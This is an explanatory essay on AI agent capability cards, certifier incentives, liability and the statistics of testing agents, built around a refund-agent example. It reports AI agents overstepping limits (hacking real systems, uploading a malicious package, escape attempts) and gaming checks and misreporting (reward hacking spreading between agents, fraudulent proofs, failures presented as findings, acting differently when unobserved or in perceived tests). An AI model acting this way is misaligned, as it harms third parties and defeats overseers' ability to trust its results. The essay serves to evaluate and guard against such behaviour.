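A reader can also mistake one kind of approval for another. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for a network of agents, separates three proofs. The card's signature shows what the publisher stated, a registrar's credential shows what the registrar recorded, and the central platform's proof shows what the platform checked and published. A registrar's credential for the refund agent would not show that it calculates refunds correctly.

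In *Cartograph* (2026), a system for finding tools that agents can use, the operator of the search system generates and signs its own description of each tool. The operator may use the publisher's text as a hint but never copies it word for word. This should remove much of the advertising, but an operator that doesn't test the tool can still repeat a false claim in its own words.

### Does anyone use these schemes?

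Ghumare reports that the official A2A software for Python and JavaScript can already sign and verify cards, but there is much less evidence that independent parties attest to what agents can do.

Grogan gives no figures from real use of AgentFacts, and Raskar and colleagues describe a prototype of part of NANDA but no live service. Xu and colleagues tested AgentDID on a practice version of the Ethereum blockchain with up to 50 pairs of agents at a time. The full check took about 13.5 seconds, and they estimate that registering an agent on the real network would cost $0.88.

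Those results show that the system is affordable and can handle many checks at once, but not that its credentials are accurate. In the prototype, the issuer fills in a template and signs it, and the paper reports no trial in which an issuer caught an agent making a false claim.

A buyer would also need somewhere to find certified agents. According to Ghumare, A2A has no standard registry, so each company has to choose or build a catalogue. For now, the refund agent's provider would probably have to send an attestation directly to the shop, which could then phone the testing company to confirm it.

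### Who pays the certifier?

Grogan expects certifiers to compete on reputation. Providers would choose respected certifiers, and a certifier that approved bad agents would lose business. He argues that this competition gives certifiers a stronger incentive to do good work than a monopoly would.

The provider is the certifier's customer and wants to pass certification. Certifiers competing for customers can win business by being lenient as easily as by being careful. Credit-rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest, because the companies that issue bonds usually pay for the ratings.

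Reputation also works only if people find out about bad certificates. Suppose a certifier reports that the refund agent decides 97% of claims correctly, when the true figure is 90%. With 1,000 claims a month, the agent would make about 100 mistakes instead of 30. The shop wouldn't know unless employees rechecked a sample of claims, and even then the certifier could reply that this shop's claims were harder than the test claims.

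A provider can exploit honest certifiers too, by going to several and showing buyers only the best result. If each certifier had a 20% chance of wrongly passing a bad agent, and their mistakes were independent, a provider that tried five would have a 67% chance of at least one pass. Certifiers could prevent this by publishing every result, or at least by registering each test before it starts.

Buyers could pay instead. They have more reason than the provider to want an accurate result, but a small shop won't spend, say, €6,000 to test an agent that issues refunds of up to €100. A trade association could split the cost among 100 shops at €60 each, although shops that didn't contribute might still benefit from the result. Or the provider could pay while a marketplace or a group of buyers picks the certifier. The certifier would then have less reason to please the provider, because the provider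 couldn't take its business elsewhere.

Raskar and colleagues leave open who should pay for the audits and how to fund the index and its descriptions without letting anyone use them to exclude competitors or charge excessive fees.

### Who is liable for a false attestation?

None of the three schemes has a rule for who should bear the loss if a certifier states that the refund agent reliably rejects edited photographs and the shop then loses €2,000 to customers who send them. Raskar and colleagues list dispute resolution as future work, and Xu and colleagues avoid the question by assuming that issuers are honest.

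The shop and the certifier normally each have a contract with the provider, but not with each other. The shop may therefore have no contract claim against the certifier, and would have to depend on whatever its country's law offers people who rely on someone else's false statement.

A certifier's legal risk would depend heavily on how the card's claims are worded. "The agent rejects edited photographs" is false if the agent regularly accepts them. "The agent rejected 48 of 50 edited photographs in our test of version 3.2" can remain true however badly the agent performs in the shop, so a certifier that fears being sued will prefer it.

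Making certifiers liable would give them a strong reason to be careful, but it would also raise their prices. If 1,000 shops relied on one €6,000 test and each lost €2,000, the certifier would owe €2 million. Few companies would accept that risk for that fee, so a certifier would probably insist on a liability cap or buy insurance. An insurer would have its own reason to check whether the certifier's tests were good.

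Until there are clearer rules, the shop's best protection is its contract with the provider. The contract can require the provider to cover losses caused by any statement on the card or in an attestation that was false when the provider supplied it. The shop should also keep the signed originals, which would help prove who made each claim and which version of the agent it described.

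## Can testing show that a card's claims are true, and for how long?

A testing company has to test the refund agent before it can honestly sign a statement about it, and how much it can learn depends on the kind of claim. It can confirm in an afternoon that the payment service rejects a €101 refund, but no amount of testing can confirm that the agent will never give one customer another customer's address. A claim that was true when tested can also be false a week later if the provider replaces the model or the shop connects a new tool.

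### Permissions, abilities and "never"

Permissions are the easiest claims to check, because a tester can read the payment service's list of what the agent's account may do and then attempt whatever the list rules out. Ordinary software enforces the €100 limit, so it will treat the thousandth payment of €101 just like the first. The tester therefore needs few repetitions and can test unusual cases instead. For example, two refunds of €60 on the same order might go through if the payment service checks each payment separately.

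One demonstration is enough to show that an agent *can* do something. If the agent reads one rambling email in German and pays the right amount, it can handle a claim in German. Testing how often it does so requires a sample of such claims.

A failed demonstration proves much less than a successful one, since the agent might succeed with better tools or instructions, or after an update. The Remote Labor Index measures how many real freelance projects AI agents can complete to a professional standard. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the best result rose from 2.5% to 16% in eight months. The newer agents could operate graphical programs, and a second agent criticised their drafts. If the refund agent's provider writes "can't reply in French", the shop shouldn't rely on that statement to keep French claims away from the agent.

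Each test an agent passes makes a "never" claim only a little more likely, and a single failure refutes it. The provider can sometimes avoid this problem by changing the claim to one about permissions. For example, if the order database releases only the records of the customer who is writing, the agent has no other customers' addresses to reveal, and the tester can check the database's rule instead of testing whether the agent keeps addresses private.

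| Claim | How to check it | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| "Can't pay more than €100" (enforced by the payment service) | Read the account's settings and attempt larger payments | The limit holds until someone changes the settings |
| "Can handle claims in German" | Demonstrate it once | The agent can do it, but not how often |
| "Decides 97% of claims correctly" | Run a sample of claims | A range of plausible rates for similar claims |
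| "Can't reply in French" | Try hard to make it reply in French | Nobody has managed it yet |
| "Never reveals another customer's address" | Make many attempts, including hostile ones | An upper limit on how often such attempts succeed |

### Eight claims in a row

Suppose the provider of a rival refund agent truthfully reports that it decides 90% of claims correctly, and the shop receives eight claims in a morning. If the results are independent, the chance that the agent gets all eight right is 0.9 multiplied by itself eight times:

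0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

So the agent would make at least one mistake on most mornings. To have a 90% chance of a morning without mistakes, it would have to decide 98.7% of claims correctly. The same arithmetic applies to a single task with eight steps, if the agent has a 90% chance of getting each step right and can't recover from a mistake.

The calculation can give a different answer when a tester runs the *same* claim eight times. An agent with a 90% success rate might have a one in ten chance of failing on any claim, or it might always get nine claims in ten right and always fail on the rest. With eight different claims, both agents have a 43% chance of a perfect score. If the tester picks one claim at random and repeats it, the first agent still has a 43% chance, but the second has a 90% chance. The shop would much prefer the second agent, because the shop could find out which claims the agent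 gets wrong and send them to an employee.

The refund agent is closer to the second kind. It made 36 mistakes in 1,200 runs, or 3%. If those mistakes had fallen at random, it would have gotten about 91% of the claims right in all three runs (0.97³), but it got 94% right. It also got four claims wrong every time, which would almost never happen by chance.

This run-to-run consistency is close to what the World Economic Forum calls predictability. Few figures have been published for agents doing office work. The most relevant are in *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* by Toloka, a company that sells data and testing services for AI. Its tasks resemble refund handling in that the agent looks up a policy, uses a business's software and has to leave the records in the right state. Each of 28 models attempts every task five times, and a task counts as reliably solved only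 if all five runs match an expert's answer. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, reliably solved 57.8% of the tasks, nearly eight percentage points more than the next best.

Fable 5's success rate in a single run must have been at least 57.8%, which is what it would be if the model had failed every run of the tasks it didn't solve all five times. If all the tasks had been equally hard and the runs independent, the rate would be about 90%, since 0.9⁵ is 0.59. The true rate is probably somewhere in between, so a provider could truthfully advertise a much higher number than 57.8% from runs like these. Toloka has a commercial interest in showing that agents need more testing, and Fable 5 is no longer Anthropic's newest model. But requiring five successes out of five is a sensible standard for an agent that pays out money.

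### Three hundred attempts without a failure

Suppose testers try to get another customer's address from the refund agent in each of 300 emails, and the agent never reveals one. The provider wants to write "never reveals customers' addresses" on the card.

If the true share of such attempts that succeed is *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that none of 300 succeeds is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. When *p* is 1%, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. An agent that gives away an address once in every hundred attempts would pass this test about one time in twenty. At 95% confidence, the testers can rule out rates above about 1%, but not lower ones.

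If no test attempt fails, dividing three by the number of attempts gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. To rule out a failure rate above one in 1,000 at that confidence level, testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure. For one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000, which would cost €15,000 if each attempt cost €0.50 to run and check.

Even the 1% depends on the attempts being independent. If the testers wrote ten emails and sent each 30 times, and the agent always responds to the same email the same way, they have really run ten tests. The true failure rate could then be as high as 26%.

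A fraudster's attempts aren't a random sample either. If 1% of possible wordings work, a fraudster who tries 100 different ones has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then keep using it. The testers should therefore include people who try to break the agent and change their approach when something almost works. The provider could then report that the agent "revealed no address in 300 differently worded attempts on version 3.2, including 100 by a security tester". This is less impressive than "never", but the shop can judge how much reassurance to take from it.

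### Benchmark scores and actual work

The underlying model's score on a public benchmark can be a poor guide to how well an agent will do a particular job, though a provider may be tempted to quote it to avoid the expense of testing. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on work that the staff of Epoch AI, a research group, do themselves. Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but on Epoch's own work GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. No model met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

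*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons for such gaps. Benchmark designers often measure progress over earlier models instead of comparing models with people, and they favour tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train their models for the test.

A score on real tasks can mislead too. In that earlier round of tests, the leading models' work met 65% of the requirements on Epoch's marking scheme, but Hong and colleagues say that the work on every task would still have needed rejection or revision if a person had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the text of the models it was studying too tightly, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the failures as an important finding about those models. A refund agent could similarly meet three requirements out of four by reading the claim correctly, calculating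 the right amount and writing a polite email, but still send the money to the wrong customer.

An overall index also hides differences between kinds of work. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

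Even benchmarks of professional work differ on which model is best. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first on GDPx, which Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, while Fable 5.2 did better on Epoch's own tasks. Both rankings can be correct because they cover different work. GDPx has 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and trading, and excludes government and real estate by design. The shop couldn't use either ranking to determine which model is better at refunds.

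The gap is wider still for public bodies. A city council that wanted an agent like this one to refund overpaid parking fines would need to know whether the agent can handle the whole process, what each case costs and whether it treats different groups of residents equally well. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, derived criteria like these from research on public administration and used a language model to check 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks against them. No benchmark met all the criteria. Only 20.7% of the papers reported cost and 1.9% reported fairness, and only one paper reported both.

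The researchers compared the language model's labels with their own for a sample of 54 papers. The model was more lenient on realism, accepting 64% of the papers against the researchers' 47%, but stricter on relevance to the public sector, accepting 15% against their 24%. It could therefore have rejected a suitable benchmark, although the researchers argue that their conclusion is safe because the model was generally more lenient than they were. Any such error would have little effect on the conclusion, because if the other labels are right, only the one paper that reported both cost and fairness could have met every criterion.

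Fairness matters to the shop as well. Suppose 320 of the 400 claims behind the provider's 94% were in English and 80 were in German. If the agent got 312 of the English claims and 64 of the German ones right, its success rate would be 97.5% in English and 80% in German. The 94% would be true, but it would badly mislead a shop with mostly German customers.

An agent can also score well without completing the task. Lassiter and Bent note that agents often exploit shortcuts to raise their benchmark scores, and that current evaluations seldom detect or penalise this. A tester who checks only whether the refund agent closed a claim might credit it for claims it hadn't resolved.

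### Agents that recognise a test

A test result is useful only if the agent behaves roughly the same way once deployed. The most detailed recent evidence comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). After several of its models broke into real computer systems, Anthropic built a simulated version of the situation and ran newer and older models in it. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. In every one of those runs, it described the situation as fake in some way in its written reasoning. In about three-quarters of them, it treated the whole environment as simulated, and in the rest it accepted that the computers were real but decided the people were bots or actors. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, also took harmful actions only after writing that the environment was a simulation.

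People usually worry about the opposite problem, an agent that behaves well during a test and badly afterwards. There is a little evidence of that too. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about its actions, the model admitted possible harm more readily if told that no outside observer would see its answers.

It isn't clear how much a model's belief that its environment is fake causes its behaviour. The belief could be an excuse the model produces when it is already pursuing the task. Anthropic edited the record of the original Mythos 5 incident to make it clearer that the environment was real, then let the model continue from there. The model acknowledged more possible harm but acted much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also notes that a model's written reasoning doesn't always include everything that influences it. In the simulated version, the models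 were right that the environment was fake.

The refund agent's sandbox might be just as easy to recognise, perhaps because every customer is called "Test Customer" or all the orders have the same date. To check whether this matters, the shop's employees could write 200 realistic claims, send a random half to the sandbox, and send the rest to the live inbox from ordinary email addresses. If the agent decided 97 of the 100 sandbox claims correctly but only 85 of the 100 live ones, the shop shouldn't rely on the sandbox result. The difference would be too large to attribute to chance, though it could have causes other than recognition, such as a faulty connection in the live system. Whatever the cause, the provider should specify on the card where it measured its figure.

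### New versions and new tools

A true card can become false as soon as the agent's model is updated, and the update may not affect every kind of behaviour in the same way. The table shows how often six of Anthropic's models took a severely harmful action in the simulated hacking exercise, and how often they tried to escape a restricted environment in a separate set of ordinary programming tasks.

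| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempted escape |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, attempted escapes fell by about a quarter while harmful actions nearly doubled. A company that repeated only the escape test would have concluded that the update made its agent safer. Anthropic warns that the absolute rates are probably too high, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and that the exact order of the models may depend on how the auditor works. Even so, the fall from 82% to 33% is large enough to take seriously.

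Performance at ordinary work can change quickly too. In October 2026, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were tied at 65% on Epoch's tasks. By mid-November, their successors were 17 points apart.

A new tool can make a card misleading even if every sentence on it stays true. Suppose the shop gives the refund agent a tool for issuing vouchers. The payment service still rejects refunds above €100, as the declaration states. But the voucher system has no such limit, so a customer could persuade the agent to issue a €300 voucher. The provider's 50 test payments above the limit didn't cover this, because the agent couldn't issue vouchers at the time.

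### A wrong description of the environment

The incidents behind Anthropic's simulated tests began when four models were wrongly told that they had no internet access during "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and find a hidden piece of text. The company that built the exercises had misconfigured them, leaving the models connected to the open internet. The models were also running without the usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard for such tests.

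Mythos 5 created an account on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack because the company had the same name as the fictional target. An unreleased research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and concluded it was a complete replica. It later realised its mistake and stopped. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon the exercise.

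Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly called the internet simulated. After a fuller investigation, it also blamed the models' reasoning, saying they had tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue and had been willing to cause harm to finish the task. Its tests before release hadn't revealed a problem this severe. It had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

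An accurate description might not have prevented the harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions after the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

The shop could make the same kind of mistake on a smaller scale. An engineer might tell the refund agent that it is working with a copy of the payment service, but connect it to the real one. The agent could then try out generous refunds that it would never pay if it expected the money to move. Before the test begins, someone should check the connection without relying on the agent or its instructions, for example by sending a one-cent payment and looking at the bank account.

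The provider's card has the same weakness. It may describe an environment where customers can send only text and photographs, but the shop may also let them send links. The test results would still be correct for the environment on the card, but that would not be the shop's environment.

### New company

An agent may also behave differently when it works with other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. The agents were instructed not to write code just to pass that test, and doing so counted as cheating. The honest options were to report the fault or to hand in working code that failed the test.

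When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 or 16, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see their teammates' work. Vaid traced this difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated. So the first-round increase came from the wording, not from having teammates.

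Agents' behavior changed when they could see their teammates' results. *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports an experiment in which 94% of agents cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, compared with 4% when the shared record contained only honest work. When a reviewing agent rejected almost every cheat, 59 of 172 agents (34%) still broke the rules. In networks of 256 agents, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over several rounds after Vaid planted a single violation, although warnings from honest agents slowed the increase.

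The effect varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. In most of the experiments, the researcher planted the first cheat, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, got a very different result. He put an approved cheat into a codebase and ran Claude Code on it 200 times. No run copied or removed the cheat. By the rule of three, the copying rate for that product in that codebase could still be as high as about 1.5%. Mawer concludes that cheating spreads through a team's rules for accepting work, and that a bad example in the code isn't enough. This fits Vaid's finding about the single sentence, but it comes from one person's test of one product.

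In a larger example, 100 Google DeepMind agents worked together on 71 open mathematical problems. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), they had correctly solved 37 when one agent found a flaw in the software that graded the proofs. Within 27 minutes, a way to exploit it had spread through the agents' shared library, and the software had accepted fraudulent proofs for the other 34. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to the library, so agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent ones. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that 14% of the agents cheated despite instructions not to. A test of any one of these agents alone could easily have missed the problem.

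Suppose the shop runs several copies of the refund agent, which share a record of past decisions. One copy finds that it can skip the check on photographs by entering "lost in the post" as the reason for a refund. The payment goes through, and the record marks the claim as resolved. The other copies may then start entering the same reason to skip the check. The provider's 94% came from an agent working alone, so it doesn't cover this situation.

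A group of agents can also cause harm that no single member would notice. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that safety is often "non-compositional", meaning that agents may be safe separately but unsafe together. In one example, hackers used Claude to split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking pieces and gave them to separate Claude agents. A customer could try something similar by submitting ten €90 claims, each handled by a different copy of the refund agent.

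### What can keep a card accurate?

Testing is still useful despite these problems, but a claim needs to specify what the provider tested, and someone has to notice when the claim no longer applies. Four measures each help with a different part of the problem.

The first is to tie each claim to a version, which prevents a provider from using old results to sell a new agent. The version has to cover the instructions and tools as well as the model, since a single sentence raised the rate of cheating from 7% to 44% in Vaid's experiments. The provider should also record the test conditions, including whether the agent worked alone and what it had been told about its surroundings. A shop that plans to run five copies with a shared record could then see that nobody has tested that arrangement. But the shop can't learn from a version number whether the new agent is better or worse than the old one.

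Repeating the tests can answer that question if the tests are large enough. Suppose an update lowers the refund agent's success rate from 97% to 94%, which doubles its mistakes. In a test of 50 refund claims, the shop should expect one or two mistakes before the update and three after it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The shop would need about 750 claims for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A small test is still worth running after every update because it would reveal a large drop. If the success rate fell to 80%, the agent would make about ten mistakes in 50 claims. The tests also need to cover several kinds of behaviour, or the shop could miss a change like the one between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

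Logs help find problems that nobody thought to test for, such as a wrong connection or a trick that spreads between agents, but only if someone searches them well. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 records of test runs and found three incidents. That search missed a fourth, which had happened in January 2026 and came to light only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found no other cases as serious. A shop that deletes its logs after 90 days could not use them to find an incident about seven months later.

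The shop should also base its checks more on what the agent did than on the agent's explanation. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads models' reasoning afterwards. It would have missed what Mythos 5 did, because it accepted the model's written claim that nothing around it was real. For refunds, the payment service's records are a safer starting point. They would show a sudden increase in parcels "lost in the post" however convincingly the agent had justified each one.

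Expiry dates deal with changes that nobody has noticed or reported. A provider may forget to announce an update, or fraudsters may invent a new trick while the agent stays the same. The date only supplements the declaration's list of changes that require a revision, because Epoch's results changed within a month and no reasonable date would catch every change in time. Claims about permissions can expire much sooner, since software can easily reread the payment service's settings every night.

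An expiry date also has to change what the agent can do. If the 94% figure expires on 1 April, the shop could program the payment service to require an employee's approval for every refund from that day until someone has repeated the tests and, under the World Economic Forum's ACAP, authorised the agent again. The extra work for employees would give the shop a good reason to run the tests in March.
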